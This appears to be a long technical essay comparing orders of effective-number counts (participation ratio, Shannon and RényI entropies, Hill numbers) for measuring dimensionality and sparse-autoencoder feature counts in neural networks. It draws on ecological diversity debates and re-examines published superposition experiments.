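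The participation ratio usually means the order-2 count of variance shares, as in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), but Pham and colleagues calculate it from absolute values without squaring them. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) use squared singular values to study the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. Their participation ratio is 0.18 of the network's size for the fly and 0.5 for a random matrix. Without squaring, the ratio for a large random matrix would be about 0.72. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls the participation ratio "effective rank", so measures called "effective rank" can differ in order as well as in weights.

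The two-neuron layer with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has singular values in the ratio 3 to 1. Its shares are 0.75 and 0.25 when computed from singular values, and 0.9 and 0.1 when computed from eigenvalues.

| Order | From singular values | From eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 (original RankMe, if the mean is zero) | 1.38 (soft rank) |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.22 (hard rank, usual participation ratio) |
| infinity | 1.33 | 1.11 (stable rank) |

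Changing the weights at order 1 lowers the count more than keeping the original weights and moving to order 2. The kexue.fm blog post *Effective Rank of a Matrix* discusses several of these counts and notes that "effective rank" has no unified definition. It reports that both singular values and their squares are commonly used in the entropy-based version.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports both order-1 counts for the same representations in a healthy language model with 1,024 dimensions. The count from covariance eigenvalues was 1.06, while RankMe was 120.13. Subtracting the mean before calculating RankMe changed it only to 121.24, so centring does not explain the gap. One dominant direction can produce such a gap. If one singular value is 480 times as large as each of the other 1,023, the count is 1.06 when the singular values are squared and about 209 when they are not.

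One good reason to prefer variance shares is that the variances along the directions add up to the total variance of the neurons (here 9 + 1 = 5 + 5), while standard deviations have no such fixed total. Another is that Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of the effective rank as an average number of significant dimensions treats the values in the formula as variances. For the two-neuron layer, this supports 1.38 rather than 1.75.

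An eigenvalue count of 1.06 is useless for detecting a collapse in the number of dimensions, because it has almost no room to fall. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* reports that rescaling each token's vector to the same size raised the count from 1.06 to 308.96. Differences in size between the token vectors had therefore caused most of the concentration.

Centring can matter too, because the original RankMe does not subtract the mean. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both RankMe and an eigenvalue count. For the eigenvalue count, it centres the activations and standardises each coordinate, so the two measures differ in more than whether the singular values are squared. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its text embeddings because the mean direction would otherwise dominate.

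After centring, the two-neuron layer has values of 9 and 1 and an order-1 count of 1.38. Without centring, a mean with a squared length of 90 along the larger direction changes the values to 99 and 1 and lowers the count to 1.06. A mean with a squared length of 8 along the smaller direction instead makes both values 9 and raises the count to 2. The centred and uncentred counts can therefore move in opposite directions if the mean shifts during training.

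## The argument over which order is right

After choosing what to add up, a researcher must also choose an order. Ecologists have argued about this choice for more than fifty years. One of their arguments, that order 1 is uniquely principled, has also been used in work on neural networks.

### From "nonconcept" to "true" diversity

In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert complained that diversity had been defined in so many ways that it now meant only "something to do with community structure", and he proposed abandoning the term. He argued that communities have many numerical properties, which need not rank communities in the same order. He also objected to the popularity of Shannon's entropy, because nobody had explained how a number of bits per individual mattered to the organisms.

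Hurlbert's example of a disagreement between indices contains an error. He compares a community of six almost equally common species with one in which a single species has 40% of the individuals and 90 rare species share the rest. He gives the second community the higher entropy but the lower order-2 count, 5.00 against 5.98. The abundances he lists actually give it an order-2 count of 6.10, so it ranks higher on both measures. His point still holds, because raising the dominant species' share to 45% lowers the count to about 4.9 and makes the two indices disagree.

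Hill's formula, published two years later, turned a quarrel over many indices into a quarrel over one number, the order.

Jost answered Hurlbert in *Entropy and Diversity*. He thought diversity was a sound concept that ecologists had confused with its indices, much as an engineer might confuse the radius of a sphere with its volume. He proposed converting each index into an effective number, which he called the "true" diversity. For a given *q*, every index that depends on the shares only through the sum of the *p*^q then gives the same answer. Simpson's concentration, its inverse and the Gini–Simpson index, for example, all convert to the order-2 count.

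The conversion settles disagreements between indices of the same order, but not between indices of different orders. In the corrected version of Hurlbert's example, each community has one "true" diversity at order 1 and another at order 2, and the two orders rank the communities differently.

Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, objected that true diversity is not what its name suggests. Jost replied in *Mismeasuring biological diversity* (2009) and kept his preference for order 1, which he and González-Oreja still called the most useful measure in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica* (2012). Ricotta and Feoli think the name "true diversities" encouraged ecologists to treat Hill numbers as the best choice for every question. The name is defensible for the units, because an effective number doubles when diversity doubles, but it is not a reason to prefer one order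 to another.

### What each order has in its favour

The best argument for order 0 is that it counts every feature equally, and rare items can matter a great deal. Hurlbert mentions the fungus that causes chestnut blight in the eastern United States and a cactus-eating moth in Queensland, which both had very low productivity but a major influence on their ecosystems. Similarly, the direction for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues found is seldom active, but a model may need it for all Arabic text.

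Hurlbert wrote that complaining that an index neglects important rare species is like complaining that the weight of a tree neglects its leaves. He suggested measuring a species' importance by removing it and adding up the resulting changes in the productivity of all species. The equivalent for a feature is to delete it and measure how the network's output changes. Order 0 can't replace that experiment because it gives rare features the same weight whether or not the network depends on them. Order 0 is also the hardest of the usual counts to estimate from a sample.

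Jost argues that order 1 is neutral because it weighs each species exactly by its frequency. Orders below 1 favour rare species disproportionately, and orders above 1 favour common ones. He adds that biologists would have discovered the order 1 measure even if information theory did not exist.

Jost's claim is less clear than it sounds. At every order, the count is the reciprocal of an average share, and that average weights each share by its frequency. A species' contribution to the entropy is also not proportional to its frequency. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, consider a site with ten species, one with a share of 0.7 and nine with about 0.033 each. The dominant species contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others 0.11, so it is 21 times as common but contributes only a little over twice as much. Jost's claim does have a precise version, but it concerns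 groups of species and depends on the chain rule, explained below.

Order 2 has the most concrete meaning. If two individuals meet at random, the probability that they belong to different species is 1 minus the sum of the squared species shares. Hurlbert illustrates this with the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace's remark that a traveller in the Amazon who wants a second tree of some species may have to search for half a mile. He recommended this probability as one of his replacements for diversity, and hoped that nobody would call it diversity. The ratio of encounters between species to encounters within species is the order-2 count minus 1, so with six equally common species it is five to one.

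An order-2 count of latents is a poor guide to how often two overlapping features interfere. The interpretation of order 2 assumes that any individual can meet any other, but which latents are active together depends on the input, and a list of shares contains no information about that.

For directions of variance, order 2 has a practical advantage that Clark and colleagues point out: one can calculate it from the covariance matrix without finding the eigenvalues. It equals the squared sum of the diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all entries. The earlier two-neuron layer, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, gives

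(5 + 5)² / (5² + 5² + 4² + 4²) = 100/82 = 1.22

which is its hard rank. Clark and colleagues use this form to derive the dimension of a network's activity from the statistics of its connections.

The remaining option is to report the whole profile, which includes the count at every order. The researcher then does not have to make a choice that the data may not support. But some decisions still require a ranking. Newman and Peres-Neto imagine a biologist who has to recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species and the other has more even abundances, so their profiles cross. The profiles show that the recommendation depends on the order, but the biologist still has to choose an order.

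### Choosing by values

Newman and Peres-Neto write that "the choice of *q* is not a scientific decision". They put diversity in the same class as fairness in sentencing and the aesthetic value of art, concepts that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about because they value different things. The philosopher Bryan Norton made a similar argument in 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that there would never be one objective measure of biodiversity, and that better understanding would make such a measure less likely. Governments face the problem in practice. Under the Kunming–Montreal biodiversity agreement, they are supposed to manage areas of high biodiversity importance, but they have to decide which areas those are.

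We can work out exactly what each order rewards. Suppose the total activity is *A*, and we slightly increase the activity of feature *i* while leaving the others alone. The logarithm of the count then changes at the rate

*q* / ((1 − *q*)*A*) × ((*p*ᵢ*D*_q)^(q−1) − 1)

When a feature becomes slightly more active and the others don't change, the count *D*_q at any positive order rises if the feature's share of total activity is below 1/*D*_q and falls if it is above. (At order 1, the derivative of ln *D*₁ with respect to the feature's activity is −ln(*p*ᵢ*D*₁)/*A*, where *p*ᵢ is the feature's share and *A* is total activity.) The order therefore sets the share that separates rare features from common ones. In a network with an order-1 count of 20 and an order-2 count of 5, these shares are 0.05 and 0.2. If a feature with a share of 0.1 becomes slightly more active, the order-1 count falls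 and the order-2 count rises.

The same calculation corrects one of Newman and Peres-Neto's examples. They say that Simpson's index gives conservation priority to dominant species because these contribute most to the sum of squares, but a larger sum of squares means a lower diversity. Their ten-species site has an order-2 count of 2.0, so the threshold is a share of 0.5. Adding individuals of the dominant species, whose share is above that threshold, would lower the count, and adding individuals of any other species would raise it. Choosing order 2 does involve a judgement that differences in rarity among rare species hardly matter.

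Their main point holds for networks if we replace values with purposes. We have reason to use a low order when we want to know everything a network can represent, and a high order when we want to know what dominates its activity.

### Choosing by predictions

A more empirical approach is to pick the order that best predicts something of interest. Roswell, Harrison and Genung (2022), in *Biodiversity-ecosystem function relationships change in sign and magnitude*, tried this with 39 datasets: three on pollination by wild bees, 32 on the biomass of reef fish and four on the biomass of tropical trees. For each dataset, they calculated every site's diversity at orders from −9 to 11 and correlated the log of diversity with the log of total pollination or biomass.

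The best order was most often −0.5, which is outside the range ecologists normally use. At that order, a site's diversity accounted for 44.5% of the variance in function on average, compared with 38.1% at order 0. In 11 datasets the best order was below −4. At orders 1 and 2 the average correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Trees were an exception. In two of the four tree datasets, the strongest correlations occurred near these orders and were negative.

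Negative orders do well here because they can track the number of individuals, which has little to do with variety. As the order falls towards minus infinity, the count approaches 1 divided by the smallest share. If the rarest species at a site has one individual out of *N*, that limit is *N*. The function in these datasets is a sum over individuals, so a measure that tracks their number is bound to predict it fairly well. Roswell and colleagues acknowledge this link but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation usually peaked before the count had turned into a measure of abundance.

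Orders 1 and 2 did badly partly because sites with higher counts at these orders tended to have more function per individual but fewer individuals, and these two effects opposed each other. If the researchers had tried to predict function per individual, they would have favoured different orders.

Negative orders also break a rule that most ecologists expect a diversity measure to follow. At these orders, the count is lowest when all species are equally common, and it rises as some become rarer. Roswell and colleagues accept this because their goal is prediction, and they doubt that any single measure will be best for every function. A similar study of networks could correlate counts at several orders with accuracy or robustness. An order that predicts one of these outcomes well may not be suitable for counting features.

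### Do axioms single out Shannon entropy?

Bereska and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for counting features at order 1. They list five properties that a feature count should have and state that only Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor, has all five. Shannon entropy is the Rényi entropy of order 1, and the Rényi entropy of each order is the logarithm of the count at that order. We can therefore test the claim by checking whether the Rényi entropies of other orders also have the five properties.

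| Property | Orders at which it holds |
|---|---|
| Entropies of independent feature sets add | all |
| Small changes in shares cause small changes in the count | all above 0 |
| Equal shares give the highest count | all from 0 upward |
| Adding a feature raises the count | 0 always; finite orders above 0 only under certain conditions |
| The entropy is the shortest possible average code length | 1 |

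If we combine two independent lists, each pair of items has a share of *p*ᵢ*r*ⱼ, so the sum of the (*p*ᵢ*r*ⱼ)^q is the sum of the *p*ᵢ^q times the sum of the *r*ⱼ^q. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by 1 − *q* gives additivity. Two independent lists with counts of 3 and 4 therefore have a joint count of 12 for any order *q*.

Requiring continuity rules out only order 0, whose count can jump after a tiny change in activity. If anything, it favours higher orders. If 1% of the activity of ten equally active features shifts to a million very rare ones, the order-1 count rises from 10 to 11.9, while the order-2 count rises only to 10.2.

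The fourth property holds at order 0, where any added feature raises the count by one, but as stated it is false at every order above 0, including Shannon's order 1. If an eleventh feature is added to ten equally active ones and accounts for 90% of the activity, the order-1 count falls from 10 to 1.7. The property does hold when the new feature's share is small enough, or when an existing feature splits in two, but in those cases it holds at every finite order from 0 upward, including order 2.

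The order-2 entropy also has the first four properties, so the case for Shannon entropy depends entirely on code length.

### The chain rule

A property missing from the list does single out Shannon entropy. Sort the features into groups. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the groups' shares of the total activity, and let *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on be the entropies within the groups. Then

*H*(all features) = *H*(groups) + *w*₁*H*₁ + *w*₂*H*₂ + …

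Shannon entropy follows the chain rule, under which the entropy of a full list equals the entropy of its groups plus the entropy within each group, weighted by the group's share. Suppose three latents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last two form one group. The groups then have shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.673. Within the second group, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.562. The rule gives 0.673 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.898, which is the entropy of the full list. The same calculation with order-2 entropies gives 0.654 + 0.4 × 0.470 = 0.842, but the order-2 entropy of the full list is 0.777.

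Shannon proved in 1948 that his entropy is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that obeys this rule, changes continuously with the shares and grows with the number of equally common items. The proof starts with the measure's value for *n* equally active features, written *A*(*n*). Sorting *mn* features into *m* groups of *n* gives *A*(*mn*) = *A*(*m*) + *A*(*n*), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm, *c* ln *n*.

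For unequal shares, suppose that each share is a fraction *k*ᵢ/*N*. Take *N* equally active features and sort them into groups of *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on. The groups have exactly the shares we want, so the chain rule becomes

*c* ln *N* = *H*(*p*) + *p*₁*c* ln *k*₁ + *p*₂*c* ln *k*₂ + …

Solving for *H*(*p*) gives −*c* times the sum of *p*ᵢ ln(*k*ᵢ/*N*), which is Shannon's formula. Because *H* is continuous, the formula also holds for irrational shares.

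Other orders have a chain rule too, but with different weights. The total count is the count of the groups multiplied by an average of the counts within them, in which each group's weight is proportional to *w*^q instead of its share *w*. In the example, the second group has 40% of the activity but a weight of 0.16/0.52, or 31%, at order 2. This gives Jost's neutrality claim a precise meaning, since order 1 is the only order that weights every group of species exactly by its share.

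In *Entropy and Diversity*, Jost notes that the literature contains many definitions of average within-community entropy for the Gini–Simpson index, which corresponds to order 2. Each definition preserves some but not all of the theorems that hold for Shannon entropy. The chain rule is therefore a strong reason to use order 1 when dividing diversity between communities, or when dividing a network's feature count among families of related features. It is not a reason to use order 1 when only comparing the total feature counts of two networks.

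### Codes for every order

The remaining argument for order 1 comes from data compression. A code assigns each item a string of zeros and ones, and an efficient code gives the shortest strings to the most common items. For a decoder to tell the strings apart, their lengths *l*ᵢ must satisfy 2^(−*l*₁) + 2^(−*l*₂) + … ≤ 1. The lowest possible average length is then at least the Shannon entropy in bits and less than one bit above it.

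This result depends on measuring cost by the average length. In 1965 the mathematician L. L. Campbell considered a different cost:

(1/*t*) log₂(*p*₁2^(*tl*₁) + *p*₂2^(*tl*₂) + …)

When *t* is positive, the penalty for a string grows faster than its length, which could be appropriate if long strings might overflow a memory buffer. When *t* is between −1 and 0, the penalty grows more slowly than length. In both cases, the lowest possible penalty is at least the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + *t*), in bits, and again less than one bit above it. As *t* approaches 0, the penalty becomes the ordinary average length and the order approaches 1. As *t* grows without limit, only the longest string matters and the order approaches 0.

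If we allow fractional lengths, the best length for item *i* is −log₂ of *p*ᵢ^q divided by the sum of all the *p*^q. For the three latents this gives:

| *t* | Order | Best lengths for shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (bits) | Lowest cost (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1.08, 1.58, 2.37 | 1.42 | 2.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.74, 1.74, 3.32 | 1.30 | 2.45 |
| −½ | 2 | 0.35, 2.35, 5.52 | 1.12 | 2.17 |

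Coding optimality thus selects order 1 only for someone who pays by the average length. No one has shown that a neural network does.

Bereska and colleagues go further and interpret the order-1 count as the minimum number of neurons that can encode the features without interference. The coding theorem does not imply this, because it concerns the bits needed to name one item at a time. Two features with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an order-1 count of 1.38, but if their strengths vary independently, an exact linear readout needs two neurons. The count can also be higher than the number of neurons needed. Ten equally common features that never occur together, each either absent or present at full strength, have a count of 10, but two neurons are enough to encode them. We can place the features around a circle in the two-neuron space and recover each one exactly with a threshold that sets its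 neighbours to zero.

Their practical advice is more cautious than this interpretation. They recommend using the count to compare networks measured in the same way, and warn against reading it as a literal number of features. Order 1 is a reasonable choice for such comparisons, but so are other orders, which may rank the networks differently.

### When the choice hardly matters

Not everyone thinks the choice is important. Clark and colleagues compare the order-1 and order-2 counts of variance directions and conclude that the two counts characterise dimension similarly. Their argument applies to eigenvalues that decay smoothly along a curve with a fixed shape and an adjustable width. If the width doubles, both counts double, so the ratio between them depends only on the shape.

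For example, if the eigenvalues decay exponentially, in proportion to e^(−*i*/*L*), and *L* is large, the count is about 2.72*L* at order 1 and 2*L* at order 2. Any two layers with this kind of decay have the same ranking at both orders, so a researcher can report only one order without losing information.

Layers with different shapes can still rank differently at the two orders. If the eigenvalues follow half of a bell curve, e^(−*i*²/2*L*²), the count is about 2.07*L* at order 1 and 1.77*L* at order 2. An exponential layer with *L* = 10 and a bell-shaped layer with *L* = 12 have order-1 counts of about 27 and 25, but order-2 counts of about 20 and 21. Such a reversal requires the layers to have similar counts. For these two shapes, the counts must be within about 17% of each other at both orders.

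The argument fails for lists with long tails, which have no single width. Bereska and colleagues report that the activity of latents in Pythia-70M follows a power law, meaning that each latent's share of the activity falls as a power of its rank. If, for illustration, the share were proportional to 1 divided by the rank, 2,100 latents would give an order-1 count of about 286 and an order-2 count of 41. With 21,000 latents, the counts would be about 1,150 and 67, so the order-1 count would quadruple while the order-2 count would grow by less than two thirds.

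## Counting sparse-autoencoder features at order 0 and order 1

The two Pythia-70M counts come from a pipeline that Bereska and colleagues published in December 2025 and applied to networks trained in several ways. An appendix to their paper gives Hill's general formula, but they draw all their conclusions about training from order-1 counts. Some of those conclusions could change at order 0 or order 2.

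### From activations to features per neuron

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations of one layer, which has *N* neurons.
2. Train an SAE on these activations. The dictionary usually has four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and the sparsity penalty *λ* is usually 0.1.
3. Calculate each latent's share of the summed activation.
4. Calculate the entropy *H* of the shares and the order-1 count, *F* = e^*H*.
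5. Divide *F* by *N* to get *ψ*, the number of effective features per neuron.

If a layer with two neurons has three latents with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then *F* is 2.45 and *ψ* is 1.23. Bereska and colleagues treat any value of *ψ* above 1 as superposition.

For convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, the pipeline treats each position as a separate input and uses the number of filters as *N*. A latent that responds to edges all over an image therefore counts as one feature.

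### A test with known features

To check the pipeline, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model compresses 20 features into 5 neurons and then reconstructs them. The probability that a feature is absent ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A toy model's weights show how it stores its features, so the researchers could calculate a reference value for *ψ* without an SAE. They then recorded 10,000 activation vectors from each model, trained an SAE with 40 latents on them and ran the pipeline. Its results correlated with the reference values at *r* = 0.94.

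An alternative measure based on the sum of the squared weights worked well on the toy models' own weights (*r* = 0.99) but failed on the SAEs' weights, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron where 1 to 4 were expected.

The test supports using an SAE, but it is a poor test of which order to use. All 20 features in a toy model appear with the same probability and draw their strengths from the same range, because importance affects only how much a badly reconstructed feature adds to the loss. The features a model stores should therefore have similar shares, and equal shares give the same count at every order. An order-2 count might have passed the test just as well. A high correlation also doesn't rule out counts that are wrong by a constant factor, since doubling every count would leave *r* unchanged.

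*SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes a harder test possible. It provides artificial activations in 768 dimensions that contain 16,384 known features with known firing probabilities. It measures sparsity by the number of dead latents and the average number of active latents per input. A researcher could also calculate the true counts at orders 0, 1 and 2 and check which ones an SAE recovers.

### Dictionary size and penalty

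Bereska and colleagues also checked whether the count keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. They used a network with 64 hidden neurons that solves three small tasks. Each input contains 12 bits, four for each task, and a code that selects one of the tasks. The network must determine whether that task's four bits contain an odd number of ones.

They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on this network. With *λ* at 0.1 or 1, the order-1 count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With *λ* at 0.01, the count kept growing, which they attribute to SAEs splitting single features into several latents. With *λ* at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

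This dependence on the settings is one reason they advise comparing only networks measured in the same way. But identical settings can still affect two networks differently. If one training method produces activations half as large as another, the squared reconstruction error falls to a quarter while the sparsity penalty falls only to a half. This has the same effect as doubling *λ*, so the count can change even if the features do not.

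*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) deals with this problem by standardising each model's activations with that model's own mean and standard deviation before training the SAE. Bereska and colleagues do not list this step among their settings.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that a network can't rely on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the three-task problem, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. As the rate rose, the order-1 count fell steadily, by up to 50%, and accuracy fell too. The count fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

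They suggest this happens because a feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. They did not test this interpretation separately.

If dropout only removed rarely used features and left the others in proportion, the counts at orders 0, 1 and 2 would all fall, although the order-2 count might barely change. But dropout could also change the shares of the remaining features. Suppose a layer without dropout has the same shares as the earlier network B (one large feature and 60 small ones), and the same layer with dropout has the shares of network A with a rare tail (ten equal features and 100 very rare ones). Dropout would then cut the order-1 count from 22.9 to 10.1 but raise the order-0 count from 61 to 110 and the order-2 count from 6 to 10. The published order-1 results are compatible with both this pattern and a fall at every order.

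### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, learns to solve new ones. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs for training. They saved it 100 times over 25,000 training steps. The order-1 count dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. They interpret this drop as the network replacing a memorised lookup table with a compact rule.

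The count also correlated at *r* = 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of network complexity from singular learning theory. This is weak evidence that the two measure the same thing, because any two quantities that decline over the same training run will correlate. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The choice of order could change when the feature count drops. If the latents for memorised answers fade to a thousandth of their former activation, they still count in full at order 0. The order-0 count might therefore fall long after the network has generalised. It could also rise at the transition, if latents for the new rule appear before the old ones stop activating.

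At order 2, the count could rise instead of falling if one latent dominated during memorisation. For example, if one latent had half of the activation and 100 others shared the rest equally, the order-1 count would be 20 and the order-2 count about 4. If ten equally active latents then replaced all 101, both counts would be 10, a fall at order 1 and a rise at order 2.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with small changes chosen to mislead a network, and adversarial training includes such inputs in the training data. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition, in which features overlap, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

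Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network. They varied the width of the networks, the image dataset, the number of classes and the strength of the attacks. The order-1 count rose in some conditions and fell in others:

- In tasks with two classes, the count rose to as much as twice its value without adversarial training.
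- In tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers.
- In tasks with three classes, it often rose under weak attacks and fell below its starting value under strong ones.
- Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 neurons or filters lost features whatever the number of classes. Networks with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the count in late layers grew up to fourfold. At a quarter of the normal width, the late growth disappeared.

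They conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those with little capacity drop some. The trend is fairly consistent, but they report exceptions, such as fully connected networks that have lower counts for two classes than for three.

The results also depend on how the layers are combined. Each network's count is an average across its layers that gives more weight to layers with more parameters. Most of ResNet-18's parameters are in its late layers, so its average mainly reflects the growth in those layers rather than the losses in the early ones.

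The gain in easy tasks would become a loss at order 2 if the added features were each weak and one feature became dominant. For example, going from network A's ten equal shares to network B's shares raises the order-1 count from 10 to 22.9 but lowers the order-2 count from 10 to 6. The opposite change would turn the loss in hard tasks into a gain at order 2. The gain in easy tasks would become a loss at order 0 if the network used fewer features, but more evenly. For example, going from network C, which has one feature at 0.8 and 100 at 0.002, to network A raises the order-1 count from 4.1 to 10 but lowers the order-0 count from 101 to 10.

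*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that vulnerability to attack in its toy models correlates almost perfectly with the number of features per dimension (*r* ≈ 0.99). This need not contradict Bereska and colleagues' results, because the toy models differ in how sparse their features are, whereas Bereska and colleagues varied the training method. Superposition and vulnerability can rise together as features become sparser, even if adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features.

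### Does the count give a minimum number of neurons?

The coding theorem does not justify reading *F* as the minimum number of neurons, but Bereska and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on this reading. They used Tracr, which converts short programs into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). One program reversed a short sequence of numbers and another sorted it. The reversal model had 45 dimensions and a *ψ* of about 0.3, which corresponds to 13 or 14 effective features.

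They then compressed the models into fewer and fewer dimensions. The counts settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed a model to fewer dimensions than its count, its performance deteriorated and eventually collapsed. For these two tasks, the order-1 count came close to the smallest number of dimensions that worked.

This agreement is unlikely to extend to language models. Bereska and colleagues think the features in these tasks are active on too many inputs for superposition to work. When features are sparse, performance need not collapse at *N* = *F*. The result also may not favour order 1, because if the 12 features are about equally active, the counts at orders 0 and 2 would be about 12 too.

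### Two figures for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues ran Pythia-70M on 20,000 text samples and used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer. The earlier figures of 21,000 active latents and 5,600 effective features come from the paper's text and describe the feed-forward layer MLP 1, but the caption of the accompanying graph gives about 10,000 effective features for the same layer, or 20 per neuron.

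The text's 5,600 features and the caption's 10,000 cannot both be order-1 counts from the same measurement. The pipeline divides by 512 neurons, which gives 11 features per neuron for the text's count and 19.5 for the caption's. The text also states that this layer reaches 20 features per neuron, which agrees with the caption's count but not its own. The paper does not explain the difference.

The discrepancy would probably be larger at order 2. Since the latents' activity follows a power law, we can assume each latent's share is proportional to 1/rank^*a* and find the exponent *a* that reproduces each figure with 21,000 latents.

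| Source of the order-1 count | Exponent *a* | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.795 | 21,000 | 5,600 | about 480 |
| Caption | 0.674 | 21,000 | 10,000 | about 1,700 |

The two figures differ by a factor of 1.8 at order 1 and about 3.6 at order 2. The order-2 values are only illustrative, because a few very active latents that depart from the power law could change them considerably. In both cases, the count still falls by more than 90% from order 0 to order 2.

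### How the type of SAE changes the shares

Different types of SAE can produce different shares from the same network. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares 610 SAEs of seven types. Besides the ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU types described earlier, it includes:

- BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token
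- Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones
- Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly
- PAnneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes shape during training so that it increasingly resembles a count of active latents

On about 122,000 tokens, nearly every latent fired at least once in every type of SAE. The order-0 count was therefore close to the dictionary size and gave almost no information about the network. But if we exclude latents that fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, Gated SAEs typically lose almost none, while some other types lose up to about 80%, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs losing the most.

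The order-0 count can also be far below the dictionary size, because a large constant part of the activations can leave latents dead. Simon and colleagues calculate the extreme case for a TopK SAE, in which the constant part is much larger than the variation and the latents' directions are still random. The same *k* latents then fire on every token. With *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents, 99.2% of the dictionary is dead. The other 64 fire equally often, so a count based on firings is 64 at every order, whatever the network represents.

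*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* does not report counts at order 1 or 2, but its data give upper limits for both. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the latents account for half of the total activation, 11.8% for three quarters and 26.6% for nine tenths. These cutoffs divide the latents into four groups, and the counts are highest if activation is spread evenly within each group. For an SAE with all three median values, the order-1 count can be at most 24% of the dictionary and the order-2 count at most 12%. With 16,384 latents, these limits are about 3,900 and 1,900, compared with a count of almost 16,384 at order 0.

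The data also suggest that some types of SAE swap ranks between orders. The table uses the median share of the dictionary that holds 90% of the activation, and the median share of each token's activation that belongs to the ten most frequently firing latents. If ten latents together have a share *m*, they add at least *m*²/10 to the sum of squared shares, so the order-2 count can't exceed 10/*m*².

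| SAE type | Latents that hold 90% of activation | Upper limit at order 1 | Share of the ten most frequent latents | Upper limit at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17.7% of dictionary | 29% of dictionary | 10.2% | **960** |
| TopK | 22.8% | 36% | 12.0% | 690 |
| PAnneal | **23.5%** | **37%** | **15.5%** | 420 |

PAnneal has the highest limit at order 1 and the lowest at order 2, because its activation extends over more of the dictionary but its most frequent latents also take a larger share. These are limits, not counts, so they do not prove a reversal. They also weight latents differently, since the order-1 limit uses summed activation and the order-2 limit uses each latent's average share per token. Matryoshka SAEs, however, are the most concentrated of the seven types by both measures, and Gated SAEs are the least.

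Some of these differences may come from the SAEs' settings rather than their type. The median number of active latents per token was 100 for TopK, 354 for ReLU, 682 for JumpReLU and 1,383 for Gated SAEs. Researchers choose this number directly in a TopK SAE, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out that reaching a target number in a JumpReLU SAE requires extensive tuning.

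The number of active latents per token also sets a minimum for every count based on firings. A latent can fire at most once per token. If 100 latents fire on an average token, no latent can have more than 1% of the firings, so the count is at least 100 at every order. For an SAE with 1,383 active latents per token, the count is at least 1,383. A researcher can therefore raise this minimum without changing the network by choosing a weaker sparsity constraint.

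Stronger sparsity also tends to concentrate activity in a few latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares SAEs of the same type and dictionary size trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Among ReLU SAEs, the correlation between sparsity and the ten most frequent latents' share of activity ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, although each correlation was computed from only six SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the correlation was similarly strong on Pythia but close to zero on Gemma. The penalty's effect on an order-2 count may therefore depend on both the SAE type and the network.

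An older comparison also depends on how rare latents are treated. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs generally have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, but at a 1% threshold, Gated SAEs can have more than JumpReLU SAEs.

Training can also change firing frequency and activation strength in different directions. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains an SAE to reconstruct activations well at many values of *k* at once. Compared with standard training, this lowers firing frequencies but gives more latents a high mean squared activation. Counts based on firings could therefore rank the two SAEs' diversity differently from counts based on squared activation.

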